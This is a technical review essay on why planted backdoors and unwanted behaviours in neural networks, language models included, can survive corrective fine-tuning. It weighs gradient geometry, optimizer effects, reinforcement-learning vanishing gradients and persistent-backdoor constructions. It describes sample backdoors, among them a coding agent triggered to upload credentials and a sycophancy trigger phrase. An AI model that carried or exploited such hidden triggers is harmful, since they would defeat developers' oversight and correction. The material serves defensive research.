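# Spectrally localized subnetworks and the survival of behaviors under corrective fine-tuning

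## The question and the concepts behind it

Developers who find an unwanted behavior in a neural network usually try to train it away, but the behavior sometimes survives. One proposed explanation involves the geometry of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If further training hardly changes certain combinations of weights, a behavior that depends on those combinations could survive.

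Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a simple version of the problem in coding agents, which are language models that repair software by editing files and running commands. An attacker trains the model to behave normally until it encounters the code comment "TEST MODE", and then to run a command that uploads the project's credentials file to the attacker's server. A developer who doesn't know about the comment downloads the model and trains it further on 5,000 records of ordinary repair work. In a model with 7 billion weights, the comment triggered the upload in every test before this further training and in 20 of 100 tests after it.

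Security researchers call a planted behavior of this kind a backdoor, and the input pattern that sets it off a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the behavior appears. Most experiments on survival use backdoors because the experimenter knows exactly which input evokes the behavior and can count how often it still appears after each round of training. Nobody has that knowledge for a behavior that arose by accident. But backdoors are somewhat artificial. A behavior deliberately trained in with a couple of thousand paired examples, as in the coding case, may be stored in the weights quite differently from one that emerged unplanned.

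The developer in this example was doing benign fine-tuning, which is further training on ordinary tasks with no aim of removing a behavior. Corrective fine-tuning is meant to remove an unwanted behavior. It uses either supervised examples of the right response or reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and reinforces the better ones. Much of the evidence on whether behaviors survive further training comes from benign fine-tuning. It may not apply to corrective fine-tuning, because corrective data may contain the inputs that bring out the behavior.

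### What training does to the weights

A neural network is a chain of matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear step after each. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) represents layer $i$ as $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$. The layer multiplies the previous layer's output $a_{i-1}$ by a matrix $w_i$, adds an offset $b_i$, and applies a function $\phi$, which in many networks replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of the matrices are called weights, and each entry of $a_i$ is the output of one neuron.

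The loss measures how far the network's outputs on some set of examples are from the desired ones. Its gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A basic training step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient, $\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the vector of all the weights and $\eta$ is the step size. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from weights set by earlier training and usually takes smaller steps.

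A gradient is computed from a particular loss on particular data. If the loss on the training examples doesn't depend on a given weight, the gradient for that weight is zero and the step doesn't change it.

A network's weights can be treated as one point in a space with an axis for each weight. A weight direction is a way of changing many weights together in fixed proportions. A training step can move far along one direction and not at all along another, even when every weight changes a little. Whether fine-tuning changes a behavior therefore depends on whether its steps have any component along the directions that affect that behavior. The usual measure is gradient overlap, the inner product of the fine-tuning gradient with the gradient of the loss that measures the behavior. When the overlap is near zero, a small step leaves the behavior roughly unchanged.

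### Singular directions and curvature

Researchers have two main ways of picking out directions to examine, and the first needs only the weight matrix. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix $W$ as a sum, $W = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, in which the vectors $v_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_k$. Each term takes the part of the input that lies along $v_k$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. The number of nonzero terms is the rank of the matrix. The weight spectrum is the full set of singular values with their vectors, and the principal directions are those with the largest values. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) applies this decomposition to the parts of a language model and treats each term as a possible separate function. Because the decomposition uses no data, it shows which directions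 a matrix acts on most strongly, but not which inputs, if any, use them.

The other way starts from the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction. Curvature is high in a sharp direction and near zero in a flat one. Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) point out in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* that the Hessian depends on the architecture, the current weights, the loss function and the data set. Calling a direction flat therefore means little without specifying the loss. A direction could be flat for the loss on ordinary code but sharp for the loss on code that contains a trigger, and a hidden behavior could depend on such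 directions.

A flat direction, meaning one with low curvature, can still have a steep slope. A tilted plane, for example, slopes but has no curvature. Near a minimum of the loss, the slope along a direction is small when the curvature is small, but a model may not start near a minimum when it is fine-tuned on a new task.

The Hessian's size is a further difficulty. The network that Marjankowska and her coauthors studied has only about 100,000 weights, but its Hessian would have ten billion entries. They computed the Hessian's three leading eigenvectors without constructing the full matrix.

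### Counting the weights in a direction

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures how many weights a direction involves. It is the sum of the fourth powers of a unit vector's entries, $\sum_j v_j^4$. Because the squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, a vector spread evenly over 10,000 weights has entries of 0.01 and an IPR of $10{,}000 \times 0.01^4 = 0.0001$. A vector spread evenly over 10 weights, with zeros everywhere else, has entries of about 0.316 and an IPR of 0.1. In both cases, 1/IPR equals the number of weights. A localized direction has a high IPR, meaning its mass is concentrated on a few weights.

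For uneven vectors, the ratio gives only an effective number of weights, which can mislead. If half of a vector's squared length sits on one weight and the other half is spread evenly over 9,999 others, the IPR is about 0.25, the same as for a vector spread evenly over four weights. Papers also define the measure differently. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a study of weight matrices, uses a participation ratio that is higher for more spread-out vectors. It equals 10 for the earlier spread-out vector and about 1.8 for the earlier concentrated one.

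Real networks come close to both extremes. Marjankowska and colleagues trained small image classifiers and tracked the sharpest Hessian eigenvector. Under Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, its IPR rose to about 0.1, equivalent to about ten of 100,000 weights. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, it drifted toward 0.00001, the value for an even spread over all the weights. The architecture and data were the same, so how localized a direction is depends partly on the optimizer.

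A pair of singular vectors defines a localized weight direction only if both vectors have a high IPR. The entries of a Hessian eigenvector correspond to weights, but those of $u_k$ and $v_k$ correspond to a matrix's outputs and inputs. The weight direction that the pair defines is the matrix $u_k v_k^\top$, whose IPR is the product of the two vectors' IPRs. If $v_k$ is nonzero for only one input and $u_k$ spreads evenly over 100 outputs, the direction covers 100 weights.

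### Three meanings of "localized"

Papers on this subject use "localized" in three senses that are easy to confuse. A localized behavior, or a localized change to a network, may involve few individual weights, few singular directions (so the matrix that describes it has low rank), or few layers or modules, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

The word "subnetwork" is used for three different things. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) popularized it for a sparse set of individual weights that can be trained alone about as well as the full network. In *Low-rank lottery tickets* (2022), Schotthöfer, Zangrando and colleagues search for "low-rank subnetworks", which have few singular directions. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) uses "sparse subnetworks" for circuits, the parts of a model's computational graph that carry out a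 particular task.

Sparsity and rank are different properties of a matrix. A 100-by-100 matrix whose entries are all the same nonzero number has rank one but uses all 10,000 weights, while one with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the highest possible rank but uses only 1 percent of the weights. A matrix can be both sparse and low-rank, but only if its singular vectors are concentrated on a few coordinates. *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (2009) proves that no matrix can be very sparse while its row and column spaces are diffuse.

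The difference shows up in large language models. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the training had changed only about 5 to 30 percent of the weights. Those weights lay in nearly every layer and nearly every matrix, and in the four models for which they list ranks, the changes had over 99 percent of the maximum rank. Such an update is localized by the number of weights changed, but not by rank or module.

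In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) located the parts of Llama 2 chat models that make them refuse harmful requests in two of the senses, as about 3 percent of individual weights or about 2.5 percent of ranks. Removing either raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from zero to over 90 percent. Confusingly, they call single weights "neurons", while Liu and his coauthors use that word for units with many weights each. Being located in few modules is also different from being located in few directions. Ahmad and colleagues found that single attention heads which earlier work had credited with one job contain several overlapping functions, along different singular directions.

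### The sheltering hypothesis and its main rival

The sheltering hypothesis holds that a behavior can survive corrective fine-tuning because it depends on localized weight directions that the gradients barely change. "Localized" has its strictest sense here, few individual weights. The hypothesis bundles three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. The spectral claim: the spectra of trained networks reveal localized directions.
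2. The gradient claim: the gradients of corrective fine-tuning barely change those directions.
3. The dependence claim: unwanted behaviors rest on those directions, and survive for that reason.

Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for the next. The ten-weight direction that Marjankowska and her coauthors found under Adam supports the spectral claim, but it doesn't suggest that the direction is protected from fine-tuning. It is the sharpest direction in the network, and they cite earlier work in which gradients lie largely in the span of such directions. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) is more relevant to protection. It reports high IPRs for the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as well as the largest, so some directions of low curvature may be localized too.

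A weight that fine-tuning left unchanged may still have had a gradient at every step, so looking for unchanged weights does not test the gradient claim. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that in reinforcement learning on language models the gradients are dense, but the number format used to store the weights rounds away any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight.

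The dependence claim needs the most evidence because it is causal. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to endorse a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger". Using only the changes in the weights, Khilar identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases. But the attack success rate (ASR) was still 0.97 after Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value. Conversely, one model still carried the readable trace after its backdoor had stopped working. A trace of a behavior in the weights therefore does not show which weights the behavior depends on.

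The main rival explanation is that the behavior survives because the corrective data never evoke it, which requires no special geometry. Liu and colleagues gave an early version of this explanation for image and speech networks. Some backdoors worked through neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs. These neurons do not affect the loss on those inputs, so ordinary fine-tuning does not change their weights. In their traffic-sign network, fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate only from 99 to 92 percent when the backdoor used such neurons, but from 90 to 42 percent when the attacker had forced it onto neurons that ordinary inputs also activate.

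Something similar happens with behavior that nobody planted as a backdoor. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The repaired model gave almost no malicious answers to the standard test questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a cue that resembles the insecure code, malicious answers were about ten times as frequent, at 0.41 percent. That rate is still low, and the chat training had reduced malicious answers under the code cue as well.

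This partial success counts against the strict form of the rival. The coding agents' ASR also fell, from 100 to 20 percent, after fine-tuning on data without the trigger, probably because hidden behaviors share machinery with ordinary ones. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin trigger. The ten attention heads most responsive to the trigger overlapped far more than expected by chance with the ten that normally encode the output language. Training that adjusts such shared heads for unrelated reasons can also disturb the backdoor, which is evidence against sheltering too, at least for behaviors built this way.

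The two explanations make different predictions when the corrective data evoke the behavior. Suppose the developer knew about the comment and trained the agent on files that contain it, with the normal command as the target. If the upload survived only because examples were missing, it should now disappear. The strong form of sheltering predicts that some of it would remain, because even these gradients would barely move the weights that carry it. That prediction is demanding, because if the upload depends on a direction, moving along that direction changes the loss on files with the comment, and training on those files will usually produce a gradient along it. A weaker form of sheltering, in which the gradients are small only because the data lack the trigger, is hard to distinguish from the missing-examples explanation.

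## Theory: when a gradient leaves a behavior in place

Let $L_b$ be the loss that measures the unwanted behavior, which is low when the network shows the behavior reliably. Let $L_c$ be the loss that corrective fine-tuning reduces, and let $G_b$ and $G_c$ be the two gradients. One training step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta G_c$. Over a short distance, the change in a smooth function is its gradient times the displacement, so

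$$L_b(\theta') \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, G_b^\top G_c .$$

Zhan and colleagues use this rule to analyze their backdoored coding agents. If the gradient overlap $G_b^\top G_c$ is negative, the step raises $L_b$ and weakens the behavior. If it is positive, the step strengthens the behavior, even if the developer intended to weaken it. If it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the behavior.

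The overlap can be near zero even when the corrective gradient is large, because two long vectors can be perpendicular. Fine-tuning can then move the weights a long way without affecting the behavior. The overlap is also near zero whenever $G_b$ is tiny. This is likely for a freshly planted backdoor, because an attacker who trains it until it works every time has brought $L_b$ close to a minimum, where it has almost no slope in any direction. The next term of the expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 G_c^\top H_b G_c$, where $H_b$ is the Hessian of $L_b$, then matters more. Near a minimum this term is never negative, and it is large if the step is in a direction where $L_b$ curves sharply. So a small overlap at the start of fine-tuning is weak evidence that the behavior is protected.

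The rule also holds only locally, as Zhan and colleagues caution. Both gradients change as the weights move, so an overlap that is zero at the first step may not stay zero.

### How fast an error shrinks

To follow many steps, take a quadratic corrective loss, $L_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i x_i^2$. Here $x_i$ is the remaining distance to the minimum along the $i$-th eigenvector of the Hessian, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along it. The gradient along that eigenvector is $\lambda_i x_i$, so each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$. With a step size of $\eta = 0.001$, three curvatures give very different results:

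| Curvature | Factor per step | Steps to halve the error | Error left after 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | about 7 | practically none |
| 1 | 0.999 | about 693 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 0.999999 | about 693,000 | 99.7% |

The curvatures are invented, but 3,000 is the number of supervised updates that Zhan and colleagues gave their agents. If removing a behavior required movement along the flattest of these directions, a run of that length would make almost no progress. A larger step size helps only a little. The error along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ grows instead of shrinking once $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, so a curvature of 100 limits the step size to 0.02. Even at that step size, halving the error in the flattest direction takes about 35,000 steps.

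A direction can have low curvature because the examples that depend on it are rare. The training loss is an average, so a group of examples that makes up a share $\pi$ of the data contributes only $\pi$ times its own gradient and curvature. If one corrective example in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the other examples don't depend on a given direction, a curvature of 10 on the trigger examples becomes 0.001 in the average. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) works through this arithmetic and shows the effect in real networks. In one test, half of the images came from 10 common classes and half from about 10,000 classes with five images each. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half.

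### Inactive units and shared outputs

A behavior can also survive because the gradient on the relevant weights is exactly zero, as in the dormant-neuron backdoors of Liu and colleagues. For example, when the input to a rectified linear unit (ReLU) is negative, the unit outputs zero, and small changes to its incoming weights have no effect.

Linear networks show the same effect without any inactive units. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyze a network with output $v^\top B x$, in which a matrix $B$ extracts features from the input $x$ and a vector $v$ combines them. With the training inputs as the rows of $X$ and their targets in $Y$, the gradient for $B$ is

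$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X .$$

Let $u$ be an input direction perpendicular to every training input, so that $Xu = 0$. The gradient times $u$ is then zero, so training never changes the features $Bu$. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, 2017) describes a similar "frozen subspace" of weights in which gradient descent does no learning.

The output for $u$ can change even when its features stay frozen, because the output is $v^\top B u$ and training changes $v$, which every input shares. Kumar and colleagues prove that this mismatch between the changed $v$ and the frozen features can produce large errors on unfamiliar inputs. Across ten tests with shifted image data, full fine-tuning was on average 7 percent less accurate than training $v$ alone. Likewise, changes to later weights could weaken the response to a trigger even if the weights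 that recognize it stay the same. A behavior is fully protected only if no weight on the path from trigger to output changes in a way that affects it.

### Strong behaviors

Some behaviors survive even though training weakens them. A language model assigns each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose only two continuations are plausible after a trigger, and the malicious one leads by 8 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.9997. If fine-tuning cuts the lead to 5, the loss $L_b$ rises about twentyfold, but the probability is still 0.993, so a test that counts successful attacks would show almost no change.

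Zhan and colleagues therefore treat the initial strength of a backdoor as a separate reason for survival, alongside the compatibility of its gradient with the gradient of benign training. Initial strength can delay the backdoor's removal even without protected directions, but that advantage eventually disappears if the same pressure continues. An attack success rate that stays high after a short run is consistent with either explanation, but the loss or the logit gap can show erosion before the success rate falls.

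### Reinforcement learning without contrast

Reinforcement learning can leave a behavior in place even when the training inputs evoke it every time. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, the model produces several answers to one prompt. The algorithm scores them, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the spread. It makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every answer gets the same score, none is above or below average, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes zero gradient, under the standard convention for groups with no spread.

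If the developer uses a KL penalty, it is the only term left, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems, each of which a small model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The reference is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so the penalty favors keeping any unwanted behavior that the model already had at that point.

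Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a more general result. For a prompt $x$ with expected reward $V(x;\theta)$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L_{out}\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\mathrm{STD}[r]^{2/3},$$

where $L_{out}$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ bounds the sensitivity of the logits to the weights, and $\mathrm{STD}[r]$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own answers. The bound doesn't depend on whether the average reward is good or bad. A model that reliably does the wrong thing gets almost no gradient, just like one that reliably does the right thing. Razin and colleagues name the reversal of an existing behavior as a case where this can cause trouble.

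Suppose a model gives a safe answer with probability $p = 0.001$ and an unsafe one otherwise, and the safe answer earns a reward of 1 while the unsafe one earns 0. The expected reward is $p$, and its derivative with respect to the logit gap between the two answers is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001. Supervised training on the safe answer minimizes $-\ln p$, whose derivative has a magnitude of $1-p$, or 0.999, which is about a thousand times as large. In GRPO with groups of eight answers, about 99.2 percent of groups would contain only unsafe answers and contribute nothing. The rare group with one safe answer produces a sizable update, so the unsafe behavior is protected only while safe answers are too rare to be sampled.

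A little supervised training can end the standstill. On some of the data sets Razin and colleagues tested, reinforcement learning that followed supervised training on 1 percent of the inputs reached 96 percent of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

### When supervised data contain the behavior

Supervised examples that evoke the behavior produce a strong signal under cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. The gradient of this loss with respect to a token's logit is $p - y$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token and $y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other (Kar, 2026, *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*). If a coding agent sees the trigger comment and gives 0.99 to the upload command and 0.01 to the normal one, and the training example contains the normal command, the gradient is 0.99 on the first logit and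 −0.99 on the second. On an ordinary example that the agent already gets right with a probability of 0.99, the gradients are about a hundredth of that size.

The chain rule multiplies this signal by the derivatives of the logits to give the gradient for the weights. If the malicious command depends on a direction in weight space, the gradient along that direction vanishes only if small movements along it leave the gap between the two logits unchanged on that input. That can happen with a saturated unit, whose output is constant over a range of inputs. A large change to a weight may then break the behavior even though a tiny change has no effect.

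An example whose correct answer has a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. In the quadratic model, if all of that loss lies along one direction with a curvature of 0.001, then $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2 = 4.6$ gives a distance of about 96 to the minimum, compared with about 3 for a curvature of 1. A flat direction can therefore account for a large corrective error only if the minimum along it is very far away, and then the loss can usually be reduced over a shorter distance along other directions. Training may move along one of them and suppress the behavior, at least on inputs like those in the corrective data, without undoing the weights that originally produced it.

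A behavior that is common in the supervised data should be hard to protect from corrective fine-tuning. If it is rare, averaging over the data shrinks its gradient in proportion to how often it appears.

### Localized, flat and barely moving

The sheltering hypothesis concerns directions that lie on few weights and barely move in training. The two properties are independent, and neither follows from low curvature. A single made-up loss is enough to show it:

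$$L_c = 50w_1^2 + 5w_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_3 + w_4 + \dots + w_{102})^2 ,$$

evaluated where all the weights are zero, in a network that has one more weight, $w_{103}$, on which the loss doesn't depend.

- The direction $w_1$ is a single weight, so its inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1. Its gradient is zero, but its curvature is 100, and training would quickly reverse any displacement.
- The direction $w_2$ is just as localized and perfectly flat, but it has a gradient of 5 and moves at every step.
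- Now raise $w_3$, lower $w_4$ by the same amount, and continue alternating up to $w_{102}$. The sum stays at zero, so this direction has no gradient and no curvature, although it covers 100 weights and has an IPR of 0.01.
- The weight $w_{103}$ is localized, flat and free of gradient.

Training does not move the weights along the last two directions, and only one of these is localized. A behavior can survive training whether it depends on a single weight or on a direction spread across many weights. We can therefore infer little about protection from evidence of localization without also measuring the gradient.

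### What Adam changes

The arithmetic above assumes plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative, which keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. Each step changes the weight by $-\eta\, m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Multiplying a weight's gradients by any constant multiplies $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ equally, so the step hardly changes. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the method, lists this invariance among its advantages.

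Adam is much faster than plain gradient descent along a direction with a tiny but steady gradient. Suppose the flattest direction in the table, with a curvature of 0.001 and an error of 1, coincides with a single weight. Plain gradient descent needs 693,000 steps to halve the error, while Adam moves the weight by about 0.001 per step and needs about 500. Kunstner and colleagues make the same argument for rare classes. In their GPT-2 experiment, Adam reduced the loss on every frequency group, while plain stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words.

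Rescaling leaves an exactly zero gradient at zero, however. A noisy gradient is an intermediate case. If a weight's gradient averages $s$ but fluctuates between batches with a much larger spread $\sigma$, then $m$ settles near $s$ and $\sqrt{v}$ near $\sigma$, so the average step is only about $\eta s/\sigma$. The number format may also round very small updates away.

Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately. If a direction involves only a few weights whose gradients are always tiny, Adam enlarges those gradients. If a flat direction is spread over many weights that also take part in sharp directions, the sharp directions determine each weight's $v$, and the small component along the flat direction stays small. Under Adam, localization should therefore make a direction with a weak gradient easier to move, which is a problem for the sheltering hypothesis. The only exceptions are gradients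 that are exactly zero or whose signal is buried in noise.

Adam does not solve the reinforcement learning problem either because, as Razin and colleagues point out, it rescales the gradient of a whole batch. Prompts whose answers all earn the same reward still contribute nothing to that gradient, so the other prompts determine the update.

Kar's analysis suggests one way that Adam-like methods could erode a behavior that never appears in the training data. Whenever a token is not the correct answer, the gradient pushes its logit down slightly. Under plain gradient descent, that push fades as the token's probability falls. Kar proves that under sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, the push does not fade for any token missing from more than half of the batches. Part of the resulting decline in logits is common to all tokens and changes no prediction,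 but rare tokens also lose probability relative to others. An attacker's web address would hardly ever appear in benign fine-tuning data, so the fine-tuning might gradually make the address harder to produce. This is an extrapolation, since Kar studied simple models trained from scratch and did not study backdoors.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step, including weights with no gradient. In AdamW, the usual modern version of Adam, the shrinkage is a separate term, $-\eta\lambda_d\theta$, which Adam's rescaling doesn't affect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical value of $\lambda_d$ for training language models. With that value and a fine-tuning step size of 0.00001, each step removes one millionth of the weight. A weight with no gradient therefore loses about 0.3 percent of its value in 3,000 steps and would take about 693,000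 steps to halve.

An older method adds the penalty to the loss, so Adam rescales it along with the rest of the gradient. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) shows that the two methods are not equivalent. The difference is very large for a weight with no other gradient, because the penalty is then the only term in $m$ and $v$, and Adam turns it into a full-sized step. A weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 2,000 steps at the same step size of 0.00001. Two developers could therefore both report "Adam with weight decay of 0.1" when one had removed a dormant backdoor and the other had left it in place.

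Over a long training run, even slow weight decay matters. Training examples that use a skill produce gradients that rebuild the weights it needs, so the weights for a rarely used skill are rebuilt less. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) found that stronger weight decay significantly raised the loss on rare tokens but left the loss on common ones largely unaffected. A short fine-tuning run with AdamW probably ends well before weight decay removes any rarely used skill.

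### Flat everywhere, or flat only on the corrective data

Some flat directions can't hold any behavior, because moving the weights along them doesn't change the network's output. For example, doubling all the weights into a ReLU, including its bias, and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output the same for every input. Training may well not move the weights along such a direction, but no behavior depends on whether it does.

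A hidden behavior requires a weight direction that affects the outputs for triggered inputs but not for the corrective data. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) measured what share of the weight directions in trained networks are flat on a particular data set. Their main network classified handwritten digits and had three hidden layers of 128 units. For each layer, they computed all the weight changes that leave the outputs on 10,000 fixed training images unchanged, as long as no unit switches on or off. Once the network was highly accurate, these changes made up 16 to 64 percent of the dimensions of the second and third layers' weights.

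Most of the flat space in the second layer came from the many units that respond to some images and not to others. Such a unit's incoming weights can change freely along input patterns that occur only while the unit is off. A unit can therefore be active on ordinary data and still have free directions, which a search for dormant units would miss.

Lanzillotta and Hofmann then added 10,000 new images of digits. Between 93.8 and 99.0 percent of the flat space in the hidden layers remained flat. The other 1 to 6 percent had been flat only on the first set, and these are the kind of directions that could carry an unexercised behavior. The share is small, but a behavior may need only one direction, and the new images were not chosen to expose hidden behaviors. Random noise and photographs of house numbers also left most of the flat space intact, so a broad sample of inputs may reveal little about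 a specific trigger.

The flat space was also stable over time. Between 99.3 and 99.9 percent of the space that was flat when the network first became highly accurate was still flat at the end of training. Lasting protection is therefore plausible when further training uses similar data, but corrective fine-tuning usually brings in new data, which these experiments did not test.

A network's outputs can change even when its loss is flat. With squared error, for example, outputs can move at right angles to the remaining error without changing the loss to first order. In smaller digit classifiers, though, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found that nearly all directions of zero loss curvature also left the outputs unchanged on the training images. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) argues that the familiar weight symmetries, which leave the outputs unchanged, do not explain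 the many near-zero curvatures. A shortage of data doesn't explain them either, since they persist when there are more examples than weights.

### A theorem about perfect persistence

In principle, a network can be built so that gradient descent does not change its weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a network with weights $w$ persistent for a loss $\ell$ if $\nabla \ell(w) = 0$. They prove that any network $N$ of depth $d$ can be converted into a network $N'$ of depth $d+1$ that gives the same output as $N$ on every input and is persistent for every loss. $N'$ is larger than $N$ by at most a constant factor, and building it takes time proportional to the size of $N$.

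The guarantee holds for any loss computed from the network's outputs, on any data, and for any number of gradient steps. If $N$ has a backdoor, $N'$ therefore keeps it exactly, even when the corrective data is full of triggered inputs.

The theorem is this strong largely because of its assumptions. The proof uses threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted input reaches a set level and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this output is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent is already nearly useless on ordinary networks of this type. The construction removes the remaining exceptions and adds a safety margin, so that changing any single weight by less than 1.5 leaves the output the same. The proof doesn't establish such a margin for changes to many weights at once, and it doesn't cover weight decay, which acts on the weights directly. The language models that developers fine-tune,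 by contrast, use units with useful derivatives. A fully persistent network would also be unable to learn anything from benign fine-tuning, which a developer would notice immediately. And because its gradient is zero in every direction, it isn't an example of an otherwise trainable network with one part that gradient descent can't change.

Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues comes closer to that picture. Its backdoors respond only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the attacker's secret key. Ordinary data never activate the part of the network that checks signatures. If that part ends in a threshold unit or a ReLU, its derivatives on those data are zero, while the rest of the network can still learn. This is the inactive-unit mechanism again, but here cryptography prevents the developer from producing the examples that would activate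 the unit. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct other backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who can inspect every weight, but they leave open how far those can be made to withstand gradient descent.

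## What the weight spectra of trained networks show

The sheltering hypothesis depends first on the claim that the spectra of trained networks reveal localized directions. Testing this claim requires a baseline, the spectrum of an untrained matrix. Random matrix theory supplies one, because a network's weights are independent random numbers before training, and large random matrices follow precise statistical laws. If a trained matrix deviates from those laws, training caused the deviation. However, a matrix that follows them may still have learned something, which matters a good deal for hidden behaviors.

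### Untrained matrices

Take a matrix with $p$ rows and $q$ columns, where $q$ is no larger than $p$, and let its entries be independent with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its aspect ratio is $\gamma = q/p$. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, the singular values of such a matrix, if it is large, fill a continuous range with sharp edges at

$$\nu_\pm = \sigma\sqrt{p}\,(1 \pm \sqrt{\gamma}) .$$

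This continuous mass is the bulk, and a value separated from it is an outlier. The bulk of a square matrix starts at zero, so outliers can only lie above it. For a matrix of 11,008 by 4,096, a common shape in language models with 7 billion weights, the bulk runs from 0.39 to 1.61 in units of $\sigma\sqrt{p}$, so outliers can also lie below it.

Training changes $\sigma$, so researchers must estimate the edges from the same spectrum they are testing. The gaps between neighboring singular values provide a test that doesn't require the edges. In a random matrix, the gaps $s$, rescaled to an average of 1, follow the Wigner surmise, $P(s) = \tfrac{\pi s}{2} e^{-\pi s^2/4}$. Very small gaps are rare, as if neighboring values repelled each other, and this holds for many kinds of random entries.

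The singular vectors of a random matrix follow the Porter–Thomas distribution, in which each entry of a unit vector of length $m$ behaves like a draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{m}$. The average fourth power of such a Gaussian is three times its squared variance, so a random vector has a baseline inverse participation ratio (IPR) of about $3/m$, compared with $1/m$ for a perfectly even vector. With 512 entries, the baseline is about 0.006, the same IPR as a vector spread evenly over 171 entries. A singular vector should count as localized only if its IPR is clearly above this baseline.

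### When a signal leaves the bulk

Suppose training adds one pattern, $\beta\, a b^\top$ with unit vectors $a$ and $b$, to a random matrix. Measure its strength by $\theta = \beta^2/(p\sigma^2)$. The pattern produces an outlier only if $\theta > \sqrt{\gamma}$, a condition known as the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold after the mathematicians who studied the transition. The largest squared singular value, divided by $p$, is then

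$$\lambda_1 = \sigma^2(1+\theta)\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{\theta}\right),$$

and the squared overlap between the leading right singular vector and the true direction $b$ is

$$\frac{1-\gamma/\theta^2}{1+\gamma/\theta} .$$

Below the threshold, $\lambda_1$ is at the edge of the bulk and the overlap is zero. In a square matrix, the overlap is 0.09 at $\theta = 1.1$ and 0.5 at $\theta = 2$, so a pattern just above the threshold produces an outlier whose direction is only weakly aligned with the pattern's.

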